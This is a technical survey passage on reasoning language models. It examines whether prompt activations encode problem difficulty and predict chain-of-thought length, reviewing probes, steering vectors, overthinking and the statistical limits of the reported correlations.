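# Internal difficulty estimates and how long reasoning models think

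## Thinking length, difficulty, and how activations are read and edited

A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem in a long passage of text, called a chain of thought, before it answers. OpenAI's o1 made the approach widely known in 2024. Open-weight models such as DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and the Qwen3 family followed, along with smaller "R1-Distill" models trained on R1's output. These models usually write more for harder problems, even though they aren't told how hard a problem is. Researchers have therefore looked inside them for an estimate of difficulty, present after the prompt ends and before the chain of thought begins, that could set how long the chain of thought will be.

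### The thinking block and its price

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. These scores are converted to probabilities, which the software uses to pick the next token. In a reasoning model, one special token opens the thinking block and another, the end-of-thinking token, closes it. The model then writes its answer. Thinking length is the number of tokens between these two special tokens. Unless the operator has set a cap, thinking continues until the software picks the end-of-thinking token, which it can do at any step. Anything else that influences thinking length must therefore change the probability of that token, either directly or by changing the text before it.

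Many newer models can also run in a non-thinking mode, with the thinking block empty or skipped. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhu and Li, 2025) lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen3 and Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron among the models that offer both modes.

Each thinking token takes another pass through the network. According to *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (Zhai, Yan and colleagues, 2026), this adds to GPU time, latency and energy use, and users routinely wait tens of seconds for an answer to begin. The benefit depends on the problem. *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared DeepSeek-R1 with Llama-3.3-70B, a conventional model. On competition mathematics, R1 averaged 2,704 tokens per response and got 96.4 percent right, while Llama averaged 553 tokens and got 75.4 percent right. On grade-school word problems, R1 again wrote almost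 five times as much, but its accuracy was less than four points higher. R1 is a much larger model, so these gains can't all be attributed to thinking. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) made a cleaner comparison by running the same model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, at its low and high reasoning settings. Its accuracy on mathematics rose from 86.6 percent at the low setting to 92.0 percent at the high one.

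Longer responses bring diminishing returns across models. *MMR-Life* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning over several images, reports that the average accuracy of 14 models rises roughly with the logarithm of response length, so each doubling of length adds about the same improvement. Larger thinking budgets helped with analogies but not with inductive reasoning.

Within a single model, the effect of length is harder to isolate because longer attempts tend to come with harder problems. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.25 between length and accuracy in ordinary samples from Qwen3-4B, but the correlation falls to about zero when paired attempts follow the same plan and differ only in word count. *To Think or Not to Think* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares each Qwen3 model's shorter and longer attempts at the same question. Length mattered mainly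 on questions that the model solved between a quarter and three quarters of the time, where accuracy peaked at or slightly below the average length of the correct responses. This is partly a result of how the questions were grouped, since accuracy can't vary much with length on questions that a model almost always or almost never solves. Even so, more thinking helps most on problems that a model solves only some of the time, which are not necessarily the hardest ones.

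### Where an early estimate would be visible

A transformer, the standard architecture of language models, keeps a vector of typically several thousand numbers for each input token. Each layer reads the vector, computes an adjustment and adds it back. This running sum is the residual stream, and its value at a given layer and token position, written $h$, is an activation. After the final layer, the vector at the last position determines the logits for the next token.

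In these models, the vector at a given position can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones, so activations in the middle of a question cannot reflect how the question ends. The model has processed the whole problem only at the end of the prompt, where it produces the first token of its thinking.

Chat software wraps each question in a fixed template, so a prompt usually ends with the template's suffix rather than the problem itself. The suffix contains a marker that closes the user's turn and another that opens the assistant's, and DeepSeek-R1's template adds the token that opens the thinking block. The activations at these last tokens are the prompt activations. They are convenient for research because the suffix is identical for every problem. Any difference in them between two problems must therefore come from the text before the suffix, including its length. It cannot come from the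 model's thinking, which has not started yet.

Researchers differ on which suffix token to read. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) tested every suffix position and layer. For programming problems, the best position was always among the last five tokens, and in half the models it was the last one. For mathematics, it varied across the last sixteen. The best readings mostly came from middle layers.

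### Human difficulty, model difficulty and thinking length

Human difficulty is how hard a problem is for people. The usual way to put a number on it comes from educational testing. The Rasch model, the simplest form of item response theory, gives each person $u$ an ability $\theta_u$ and each problem $i$ a difficulty $b_i$, and sets the chance of a correct answer to

$$P(u \text{ solves } i) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_u - b_i)}}.$$

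Only the gap between ability and difficulty counts. Someone whose ability equals the problem's difficulty has an even chance, and someone one unit above it has a 73 percent chance. Fitting the model to exam results yields abilities and difficulties on a common scale. Ding, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Easy2Hard-Bench*, add a guessing term $c_i$ for multiple-choice questions, which turns the formula into $c_i + (1 - c_i)P$; with $c_i = 0$ it is the Rasch model again. Their collection supplies many of the difficulty labels in this field. The datasets that recur are these:

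| Dataset | Problems | Where the difficulty label comes from |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | High-school competition problems in seven subjects; MATH500 is a subset of 500 | Levels 1 to 5, following the Art of Problem Solving community's scale |
| AMC (in Easy2Hard-Bench) | About 4,000 problems from the American contests AMC, AIME and HMMT | Share of students who solved each problem, converted by item response theory |
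| Codeforces (in Easy2Hard-Bench) | Competitive-programming tasks | Contestants' results, converted by Glicko-2, a relative of the Elo chess rating that treats each attempt as a game between contestant and problem |
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems that need a few steps of arithmetic | In Easy2Hard-Bench, the results of thousands of language models |

Model difficulty is how hard a problem is for one particular model. Because sampling is random, the same model may solve a problem on one attempt and miss it on the next, so the natural measure is a success rate. Lugoloobi and Foster's team draw $K$ answers $a_1, \dots, a_K$ to a question whose correct answer is $y^*$ and compute

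$$\hat{s} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[a_k = y^*],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A low rate means a hard problem. The estimate is only as good as $K$. Lugoloobi and colleagues used 50 attempts for small Qwen models and, to save money, 5 for GPT-OSS-20B. For a problem that a model solves half the time, the standard error is about 0.07 with 50 attempts and 0.22 with 5. No predictor can match labels that noisy very closely, which matters when its score for the larger model comes out low.

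The GSM8K labels in the table fit neither definition. They describe difficulty for a large group of models, and a problem that most of them fail may be easy for the model under study. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, built a similar scale by fitting a Rasch model to repeated runs of 32 language models. The scale's ordering of problems agreed only moderately with the human-based ones, with rank correlations of 0.42 for MATH levels and 0.55 for Codeforces ratings.

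Thinking length measures behaviour, and it does not always track difficulty of either kind. Multiplying two eight-digit numbers by hand takes many steps but is conceptually trivial, while a hard competition problem may have a three-line solution that depends on seeing a trick. Length also varies between attempts at the same problem, and any cap on response length hides how long the longest attempts would have been. Across a broad set of problems, length and both kinds of difficulty still tend to rise together, so a predictor of one will usually predict the other two to some extent. An experiment that measures only one of them therefore cannot show which one the activations encode.

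### Probes, mean differences and steering

A probe is a small predictor that researchers fit to activations while the model itself stays frozen. Most are linear: they multiply each number in the activation by a weight and add up the results. Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, predict thinking length $y_i$ from the activation $h_i$ at the last prompt token by choosing the weights $w$ and offset $w_0$ that minimise

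$$\sum_i \left(y_i - w \cdot h_i - w_0\right)^2 + \alpha \lVert w \rVert_1.$$

The first term is the squared error, and the second penalises the total size of the weights, with strength $\alpha$. This version, called the Lasso, sets many weights to exactly zero, while ridge regression penalises squared weights instead and shrinks them all. For yes-or-no targets, such as whether the model will solve the problem, the logistic regression loss replaces the squared error.

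Some penalty is necessary because Lugoloobi and Russell fitted probes on 500 problems per dataset, fewer than the number of values in a single activation of a large model. With so few problems, an unpenalised linear probe can fit almost any labels, even random ones. Evidence for an encoding therefore has to come from problems the probe did not see during fitting. Lugoloobi and Russell used five-fold cross-validation, which fits on four fifths of the data, tests on the remaining fifth, and repeats until each fifth has been tested. They then used those same scores to choose which combination of layer and position to report, which biases the result slightly upward. In the 2026 follow-up, Lugoloobi et al. chose the layer and position on validation problems and evaluated that choice once on a separate test set.

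Two scores recur in this work. Spearman correlation compares two rankings of the same items and ranges from −1 (reversed order) to 1 (identical order), with 0 meaning no relation. For yes-or-no outcomes, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

A second way to find a direction in activation space needs no fitting. Sheng and colleagues average the prompt activations over the problems $D_i$ at level $i$ of MATH, do the same for the easiest level, and subtract:

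$$r_{i \leftarrow 1} = \frac{1}{|D_i|}\sum_{h \in D_i} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_1|}\sum_{h \in D_1} h.$$

Levels 2 to 5 give four such difference-in-means vectors, and the team calls their average, $r$, the pre-allocation vector. It is one example of a difficulty direction, a direction along which problems line up from easy to hard. A probe's weights give another, which can differ from $r$ because the weights reflect whatever helps prediction, while the mean difference also includes everything else that separates hard problems from easy ones on average, such as topic or the amount of notation. The same subtraction works with other contrasts, such as prompts that ask for much deliberation and prompts that ask for little, whatever the difficulty of the problem, which gives an effort direction.

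Steering turns such a vector into an experiment. While the model runs, the researcher replaces its activation with

$$h' = h + \lambda r,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size and sign of the push, and watches what changes in the output. Values of $\lambda$ mean little across papers, because they depend on the length of $r$. Sheng's team used values between −0.2 and 0.2 with their mean difference; Lugoloobi and Russell used values between −3 and 3 with the weights of a probe.

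### Overthinking and underthinking

The terms "overthinking" and "underthinking" entered the literature on reasoning models within about a month of each other, from overlapping teams at Tencent. Overthinking came first, in December 2024, and was used to mean spending thinking tokens that do not improve the answer. Chen and colleagues asked several models what 2 plus 3 is, and the reasoning models used on average 1,953 percent more tokens than conventional ones to reach the same answer. One of them, QwQ-32B-Preview, had the answer after 39 tokens but continued to 901, working through 13 solutions in all. On the team's mathematics benchmarks, the first solution was correct in more than 92 percent of the responses that contained a correct answer.

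Zhai's team later measured how much of a model's reasoning was redundant. They cut a correct chain of thought after each step in turn, inserted the end-of-thinking token, and noted the earliest cut at which the model answered correctly. They counted every step after that cut as redundant. By this measure, 61 to 93 percent of steps were redundant across four models and two benchmarks. The estimate is generous because the steps after a lucky early guess also count as redundant. When a different model, GPT-4o-mini, answered from the same truncated text, the range fell to 31–60 percent.

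In January 2025, *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term "underthinking" for abandoning a promising line of reasoning too early. Wrong responses to problems from the AIME contest contained 225 percent more tokens than correct ones, and far more switches of approach. The team also reported that over 70 percent of wrong responses contained at least one thought that would have led to the right answer. That figure is shaky because the two language models that judged the thoughts were given the correct answer, and in a check they passed about 18 percent of thoughts from failed attempts. If such errors were independent, a response with ten worthless thoughts would have an 87 percent chance of containing at least one that the judges would pass.

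Other papers use "underthinking" more loosely, to mean thinking too little on a problem that needs more. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) applies it to models that do no separate thinking, such as GPT-4o, which scored 95.3 percent on the benchmark's simple questions and 9.8 percent on its hard ones. The two usages describe nearly opposite behaviour, since Wang's underthinking models write too much and GPT-4o writes too little. Underestimating a problem's difficulty could explain why a model stops too early, but it doesn't obviously explain why a model would write thousands of tokens while changing approach every few hundred.

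### From encoding to cause

The idea that reasoning models set their thinking length by an internal estimate of difficulty involves several claims, each stronger than the one before. The weakest is that prompt activations encode difficulty. A probe that correctly ranks unseen problems by difficulty supports this claim, provided that it does better than a predictor that uses only the wording and that the experimenter can say for whom the labels measure difficulty.

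Thinking length can be predicted from prompt activations, but the prediction may not depend on the encoding of difficulty. Geometry problems might lead to longer thinking than algebra problems, for example, and a probe that detected only the topic would then predict length quite well.

The strongest claim is that the encoding of difficulty causes thinking length, so changing the estimate would change how long the model thinks. Probes cannot establish this, because a model may carry information that its later computation does not use. Steering is the obvious test, and adding a difficulty direction does change thinking length. The strength of this evidence depends on where the vector is added. Sheng's team added theirs at every layer and token position, including the thinking tokens, so the change in length may not have come from anything present when the prompt ended.

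## Predicting thinking length from the prompt

Sheng and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict thinking length, and its predictions correlate strongly with the number of tokens the model then writes. This is the best-known evidence that thinking length is roughly settled by the end of the prompt. Whether it amounts to planning depends partly on why the model thinks longer about some problems than others, and partly on how much the length changes when the same model answers the same prompt twice.

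### The length probe

Sheng and colleagues gave each model the problems in MATH, with an instruction to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box. They recorded the activation at the token that opens the thinking block. They then randomly split the problems into 90% for training and 10% for testing, and fitted a separate Lasso regression at every layer, with penalty strength $\alpha = 10$.

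They tested this on four R1-Distill-Qwen models, with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, and on QwQ-32B. In all five, the correlation between predicted and actual length passed 0.8, and it was higher in later layers. Because all five models descend from Qwen, the team repeated the test on R1-Distill-Llama-8B, where the correlation was between 0.842 and 0.848 at each of layers 25 to 30.

For one of the Qwen models, the team highlights a correlation of 0.84. Squaring this shows that, before the model has written any thinking tokens, the probe accounts for about 71 percent of the variance in thinking length. Sheng and colleagues conclude that these models plan their thinking length, which the team calls "reasoning strength", in advance.

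### Correlation between levels and within them

MATH problems span five levels of human difficulty, and the models write more at the higher levels. That alone can produce a high correlation. Take an invented example with equally many problems at each of five levels, where the mean thinking lengths are 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000 tokens. Within each level, lengths scatter around the mean with a standard deviation of 1,000. The variance between the level means is

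$$\frac{(-2000)^2 + (-1000)^2 + 0^2 + 1000^2 + 2000^2}{5} = 2{,}000{,}000,$$

and the variance within levels is 1,000,000, which makes 3,000,000 in total. Now take a predictor that receives only the level and always returns that level's mean. It captures all of the variance between levels and none of the variance within them, so its correlation with actual length is

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{2{,}000{,}000}{3{,}000{,}000}} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{3}} \approx 0.82.$$

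This predictor cannot tell any two problems at the same level apart, yet it scores about as well as the published probes.

The result is sensitive to how much length varies within each level. The table below keeps the five means fixed and varies only the standard deviation. The last column shows how well a probe would have to predict length within each level to reach 0.84 overall, if it also identified the level perfectly.

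| Standard deviation within levels (invented) | Correlation from the level alone | Within-level correlation needed for 0.84 overall |
|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens | 0.94 | None: 0.84 is worse than the level alone |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| 1,500 tokens | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 2,000 tokens | 0.58 | 0.75 |

An overall correlation of 0.84 therefore doesn't show how well the probe distinguishes problems of equal difficulty. Separate correlations for each level would show this, but Sheng and colleagues don't report them, or how well the level alone predicts length. They find that their pre-allocation vectors grow roughly in proportion to the extra tokens that each level takes, but this also compares levels rather than individual problems.

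The prompt doesn't state the problem's difficulty level, so a probe that recovers only the level has still found something in the activations related to difficulty. This is a much weaker result than finding an estimate of how long the particular problem will take. The problem's topic could inflate the correlation in the same way.

### The ceiling set by sampling

No probe on prompt activations can predict length perfectly. The same prompt produces the same activations every time, but sampling makes the responses differ in length. Let $V_p$ be the variance of the prompts' true mean lengths, and $V_s$ the average variance between responses to the same prompt. If each length label is an average over $K$ responses, the best possible predictor, which returns every prompt's true mean, reaches a correlation of

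$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{V_p}{V_p + V_s/K}}.$$

Suppose that half of the within-level variance in the invented example (the version with a standard deviation of 1,000) comes from sampling. Then $V_p$ is 2,500,000 and $V_s$ is 500,000. The ceiling on the correlation is 0.91 with one response per prompt and 0.99 with the average of eight. Averaging also raises the correlation of the predictor that receives only the level, from 0.82 to 0.88. A probe scoring 0.84 would do slightly better than that predictor if the labels came from single responses, but worse if they were averages of eight. Sheng and colleagues sampled eight responses per question to measure accuracy, but they do not state whether their length labels come from single responses or averages.

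This variation is easiest to see in conventional models. In *Robust Length Prediction*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) drew 16 responses per prompt from Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. A response's length typically differed from the median for its prompt by between 11.5 percent, for Qwen on grade-school mathematics, and 18.2 percent, for Llama on tasks with long documents. The distributions also have long tails. On six prompts chosen as illustrations, the longest response was about two to four times the median.

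Because of these tails, the team trained its predictors on the median of 16 lengths instead of one sampled length. Across four kinds of task on Qwen, the average error was 61 tokens. It rose to 66 when the predictors were trained on single lengths, and to 81 when they were also tested on single lengths. Most of the increase therefore came from noise in the test labels, which a better predictor could not have removed. A low correlation on single responses may likewise be due more to the sampling than to the activations.

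Reasoning models may differ in how much their thinking length varies between attempts at the same problem. Zhai and colleagues compared up to three correct responses per problem and measured how much the redundant share of the reasoning varied. The average standard deviation was under 0.05 for QwQ and Qwen3, but as high as 0.11 among R1 and its distilled models. They infer that R1-type models may solve a problem quickly on one attempt and struggle with it on the next, while QwQ and Qwen3 write at a habitual length. If so, even the best prediction of length from the prompt would be less accurate for the R1-Distill models than for QwQ. The evidence is indirect, since the team measured variation in redundancy, not length. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) samples ten responses per question from a 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill model and uses the variation among them to study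 the effect of length while the problem stays fixed.

In reinforcement learning, the training software routinely draws several responses to each prompt and compares them. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Output Length via Entropy-Guided Representations*, argue that any length estimate made from the prompt alone is unreliable in this setting. They instead revise the estimate after every token. On responses collected during the training of Qwen2.5-7B, this cut the average error from 95 tokens to 81.

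### Other predictors

Much of the work on length prediction comes from engineers who want to schedule requests and reserve memory efficiently, and it offers some evidence on which activations to read. To predict length before generation, Xie and colleagues average the activations of all the prompt's tokens, weighting more heavily those where the model is less certain what comes next. On the reasoning tasks in their benchmark, this gave an average error of 134 tokens for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 139 when they read only the last token. TRAIL, an earlier method based on hidden states, did better than both, at 124. In all eight tests by Wang, Qian and colleagues, the weighted average did worse than the last token. In their implementation, the weights concentrated on a few early tokens, whose activations cannot reflect the rest of the prompt. The last token, which Sheng's team used, looks like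 the safer choice.

Brown, Muppidi and Shahout (2026), in *Predictive Scheduling for Efficient Inference-Time Reasoning in Large Language Models*, predict a different quantity, how soon a model could answer correctly if it had to stop thinking. They had R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B generate 100 chains of thought for each GSM8K question. Every 16 tokens, up to 256, they inserted a sentence that forces a final answer and recorded the share of the 100 answers that were correct, which gave 16 success rates per question. A small neural network then predicted all 16 rates from one layer's activation, computed before the model began thinking.

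Layers 12 to 17 of the model's 28 gave the best predictions, with a peak correlation of 0.742 at layer 16. Correlations stayed below 0.6 in layers 1 to 6 and fell back to about 0.6 in layers 21 to 28. Sheng's team used the same model and found that predictions kept improving with depth. The two experiments used different datasets, probe types and targets, and it isn't clear which difference explains the disagreement. Lugoloobi and Russell also found that difficulty was easiest to read from middle layers, which would be consistent with Brown's probes mainly detecting how hard the question is for the model.

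The 0.742 correlation needs the same caution as Sheng's figure. Success rates rise with the token budget on most questions, so if the correlation pools all 16 budgets, part of it reflects the budget and not the question. Brown and colleagues also fine-tuned a copy of the model to make the prediction from the question's text, and it reached only 0.444. That score is a poor measure of how much can be predicted from the wording, because the copy starts with the same internal activations and could in principle have matched the probe.

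The team uses the predictions to divide a shared token budget among a batch of questions. Each question gets 16 tokens, then the question with the largest predicted gain in accuracy gets 16 more, and this step repeats until the budget runs out. At best, their methods scored 7.9 percentage points higher than an equal split of the same number of tokens. The version that used the layer-16 predictions beat the equal split only at average budgets up to about 96 tokens per question. Above that, its prediction errors outweighed the benefit of flexible allocation. All these budgets are small, and they concern how much thinking a question needs. A model that overthinks may write far more than that without a limit, so a method that predicts need well could still predict thinking length poorly.

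*Fuel Gauge* (Yang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studies models that take images and video as well as text. It trains a small network of about 82,000 parameters to estimate what fraction of the thinking remains. The network's input is the model's last eight activations at one layer, and the correct estimate at token $i$ of an $N$-token chain is $1 - i/N$. The method then fits a straight line, starting from 1, to all the estimates so far and takes the point where the line reaches zero as the predicted length.

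The table gives some of their results. The error is the average miss divided by the average actual length. The "direct" method uses the same inputs and a similar network but predicts the length itself.

| Test | Model | Always guess the training mean | Direct | Fuel Gauge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science, text) | Qwen3-8B | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| MathVision (mathematics with images) | Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
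| LongVideoBench (clips of up to 15 seconds) | Qwen3-VL-4B | 3.71 | 4.78 | 0.45 |

These large improvements also help with memory. On GPQA-Diamond, the software running Qwen3-8B had to request memory about 40 times instead of 533. But Fuel Gauge does not predict length from the prompt alone. It has no forecast before thinking starts, because the correct reading is then 1 for every problem and the method needs a second point to fit a line. Its errors also cannot be compared with Sheng's correlations, because they are averaged over every step of the thinking, including late steps where most of the chain already exists.

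Yang and colleagues nevertheless hold that the prompt determines length well enough to predict it. They describe the chain of thought as a Bernoulli process, in which every token has the same chance $p$ of ending the thinking. Taken literally, this means that the lengths for a given prompt would have a mean of $1/p$ and a standard deviation almost as large. In the ceiling formula, $V_s$ would then be at least about as large as $V_p$, so even a predictor that had the exact $p$ for every prompt could not exceed a correlation of about $\sqrt{1/2}$, or 0.71, on single responses. If Sheng's labels are single responses, their correlations above 0.8 rule out such a process. Fuel Gauge's own success also counts against it, because the method reads a falling "fuel level", and with a fixed chance of stopping, the expected number of remaining tokens would stay the same at every step.

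### A stored budget, features of the problem, or the topic

Even if a probe predicted length well on clean labels and among problems of the same level, there would still be three quite different explanations.

Sheng's team favours the explanation that the model stores a budget. Some quantity in the prompt activations would represent how much thinking is to come, and the model's later computation would use it to determine when to stop.

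Alternatively, the activations may hold features of the problem that predict length, but no estimate of length. When a model multiplies two long numbers digit by digit, the number of digits largely fixes the number of steps, and the model can stop when the steps are done. A probe could use the digit count to make an accurate forecast that the model never makes. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar task, in which the model must say whether a given digit occurs an odd or even number of times in a sequence. Probes trained to predict the final answer from activations during the chain of thought stayed near 50 percent accuracy, no better than guessing, until the model had counted the last digit, and then passed 90 percent. The activations thus gave no early sign of the answer, although the length of the sequence, visible in the prompt, should be a good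 guide to how long the counting will take. The paper concludes that models mostly prepare the next step and have no precise plan for the whole solution. Its answer probes don't test whether a model could hold a rough estimate of length without such a plan.

The third possibility is that the activations represent only the topic, and the regression has learned from its training data which topics lead to longer thinking. The direct method in Yang's comparison shows how much such a regression can depend on its training set. The team trained it on questions about images and tested it on questions about video, which the models answer with much shorter thinking. On the video tests, its average error was about 5 to 10 times the actual length.

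Comparing problems with the same subject and difficulty level would show whether topic is enough to predict thinking length, as would a baseline that uses only the prompt's wording. Neither comparison can show whether the model stores a planned length or only features that lead to one, because a probe can just as easily calculate the length from those features. A model doesn't need a forecast at the start to stop at the right time, since it can check after each step whether it has finished. Xie and colleagues' reasoning that a model able to determine when to stop must already carry signals about the eventual length in its internal states therefore doesn't hold for the states at the end of the prompt.

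Sheng and colleagues also tested their predictors outside mathematics. They took 100 general instructions from the AlpacaEval dataset and made a second version of each with an attack designed to provoke overthinking. The predicted lengths were much higher for the attacked versions. This is a useful warning signal for operators, but the attack changes the prompt, so all three explanations predict the same result. Distinguishing a budget from mere features of the prompt requires an intervention that changes the supposed budget but not the problem.

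## Whose difficulty the activations encode

A reasoning model that set its thinking length by how hard a problem is for people, rather than for itself, would think at length about contest problems it almost always solves and only briefly about problems that people find easy but it gets wrong. Researchers have fitted probes to predict both kinds of difficulty from prompt activations. Human difficulty is consistently easier to predict, though the published correlations exaggerate the difference.

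### Probes on 60 models

Lugoloobi and Russell fitted linear probes to 60 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, including general, mathematical and coding models as well as reasoning models. To describe the effect of size, they took each model's best cross-validated Spearman correlation over all layers and suffix positions, $\rho$, and fitted the curve

$$1 - \rho = C \cdot N^{-\alpha},$$

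where $N$ is the number of parameters and $C$ is a constant. The left side is the gap to a perfect ranking, and a larger $\alpha$ means that the gap closes faster as models grow.

| Dataset | Whose results supply the labels | Best correlation | $\alpha$ | Reduction in the gap with ten times the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC | Students | 0.88 (R1-Distill-Llama-70B) | 0.045 | 10 percent |
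| Codeforces | Human contestants | 0.81 (Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct) | 0.066 | 14 percent |
| GSM8K | Language models | 0.58 (Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct) | 0.020 | 4.5 percent |

Model size has a modest effect. It explains 12 percent of the variation between models (in logarithms) on GSM8K and 40 percent on AMC. Every model tested on AMC scored between 0.82 and 0.88. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct scored 0.85, although it later solved only 7 percent of past AIME problems in tests by Lugoloobi and colleagues. A model evidently doesn't need to be able to solve competition problems for its activations to show how hard students find them.

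Asking a model directly gives much worse results. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) reports that language models' stated estimates align poorly with how difficult students actually find the problems, and that larger models agree more with one another without getting reliably closer to the students. This is compatible with the probe results because Lugoloobi and Russell trained their probes on 400 problems labeled with human difficulty in each round of cross-validation, whereas the prompted models were given no examples. A high probe score therefore shows only that the activations contain enough information for a probe trained on human labels to reconstruct the human ranking.

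### Two labels for the same problems

Lugoloobi and Russell conclude from the gap between 0.88 and 0.58 that models encode human difficulty better than difficulty for language models. But the human difficulty labels are for AMC problems, and the language-model labels are for GSM8K problems. The AMC collection ranges from a question about frosting cupcakes to the hardest problems of a university-run tournament, while GSM8K contains only grade-school word problems.

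A narrower range of difficulty lowers a correlation even if the probe is equally accurate. Suppose that a probe's prediction is the true difficulty plus a random error of fixed size. With a spread of difficulty $\sigma_b$ and an error of $\sigma_e$, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sigma_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_e^2}}.$$

If a probe scores 0.88 on one set of problems, it would score 0.58 on a set with 38 percent of the spread in difficulty. We don't know whether GSM8K's spread is that much narrower, because Ding and colleagues put each dataset's difficulties on a separate scale from 0 to 1. The GSM8K labels, which are derived from language models, also fit human judgment fairly well. When Ding's team showed people pairs of GSM8K problems and asked which was harder, the majority usually agreed with the labels.

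In another paper, Lugoloobi, Foster and others removed the confound by adding each model's own success rate to the AMC problems, which already had human difficulty scores. They fitted the probes on 640 problems, used 160 more to choose the layer and position, and tested them on 2,975.

| Model | Correlation with human difficulty | Correlation with the model's success rate | Attempts per problem |
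|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.85 | 0.64 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.87 | 0.64 | 50 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 0.84 | 0.58 | 5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 0.83 | 0.50 | 5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 0.83 | 0.40 | 5 |

Human difficulty does better in every row, so the choice of problems cannot fully explain its advantage. The labels still differ in quality. Each human score is based on many students, and the scores spread across the whole scale. The success rates come from at most 50 attempts, and many of them are probably at or near 0 or 1.

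At all three effort levels, the success probes' predictions identified GPT-OSS-20B's failures better than the students' scores did. As effort rose, the correlation between those predictions and human difficulty fell from about 0.65 to about 0.45. Lugoloobi and colleagues infer that the model encodes how hard a problem is for the model itself, which differs from how hard it is for people.

That inference needs a further test, because a probe can predict one model's failures using information that any model would extract from the problem. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) ran this test by predicting one model's success from another model's activations. It used Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and any two of them both succeeded or both failed on about three quarters of the mathematics problems. With that much agreement, a probe trained on another model's activations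 could score well by predicting that other model's success. The team therefore also scored the probes on only the problems that one model solved and the other missed, between 2,519 and 2,967 MATH problems for each pair.

A model's own activations gave no advantage in mathematics. In a version of the test that added Qwen3-32B, probes on a model's own activations scored 0.004 to 0.011 lower in AUROC, averaged over layers, than the best probe on another model's activations, although choosing the best of several other models slightly favours them. On trivia questions, probes on the model's own activations scored 0.015 to 0.034 higher. A natural explanation is that two models may have memorised different facts, while the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends more on the problem itself.

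Other work on factual questions fits this pattern. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) found a direction in the activations for trivia questions that predicted correct answers. It also predicted them on other knowledge datasets, and did so better than the models' stated confidence. According to Lugoloobi and colleagues, the method was much weaker on GSM8K, with an AUROC of about 0.6 to 0.7.

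For mathematics, "model-specific" describes the label a probe is trained on better than the activations it reads. The prompt activations contain features of the problem, and a probe can weight these features to predict students' results, the model's own success or a different model's success. Ashuach's three main models are conventional, so the result may not hold for a model that thinks for thousands of tokens before it answers.

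### Why success is harder to predict at high effort

The last three rows of the table show GPT-OSS-20B at different reasoning settings. As the model thinks more, its success rate becomes harder to predict, while human difficulty remains just as easy to predict. Lugoloobi and colleagues report a similar decline for a yes-or-no target, whether the most common of five answers is correct. The average AUROC fell from 0.78 at low effort to 0.64 at high effort, even though the model's accuracy rose.

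The two trends come from different data. The AUROC is an average over three test sets, while the accuracy figures the team presents with it are for MATH alone. The next table shows each test set separately and adds AMC, which is not part of the average. The failure counts are approximations calculated from the reported accuracies.

| Test set | Failures, low effort | Failures, high effort | AUROC, low | AUROC, medium | AUROC, high |
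|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 670 | 400 | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.855 |
| GSM8K | 132 | 74 | 0.767 | 0.660 | 0.680 |
| AIME 2025 | 18 | 2 | 0.731 | 0.600 | 0.375 |
| AMC | 1,181 | 485 | 0.793 | 0.735 | 0.691 |

The fall in the average AUROC from 0.78 to 0.64 is very weak evidence of a general decline. The AUROC did not fall on MATH, and about four fifths of the drop in the average comes from AIME 2025, where the model missed only two of 30 problems at high effort. The AUROC there compares just 56 pairs of one failed and one solved problem, and a value of 0.375 means that the probe ordered 21 of them correctly. Moving one failed problem from one end of the ranking to the other would change that value by 0.5.

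The AMC result is much more reliable because the test set still contains hundreds of failures at high effort. The AUROC fell by 0.10, and the correlation with success rate fell from 0.58 to 0.40.

Much of the fall in correlation could come from the labels. As GPT-OSS-20B improves, more problems have a perfect success rate. Spearman correlation gives all of these problems the same rank, so even a predictor that knew their true order would get no credit for it. If the model solves a share $p$ of problems on every attempt and the remaining share $q$ on none, the highest correlation that such a predictor can reach is

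$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{1 - p^3 - q^3}.$$

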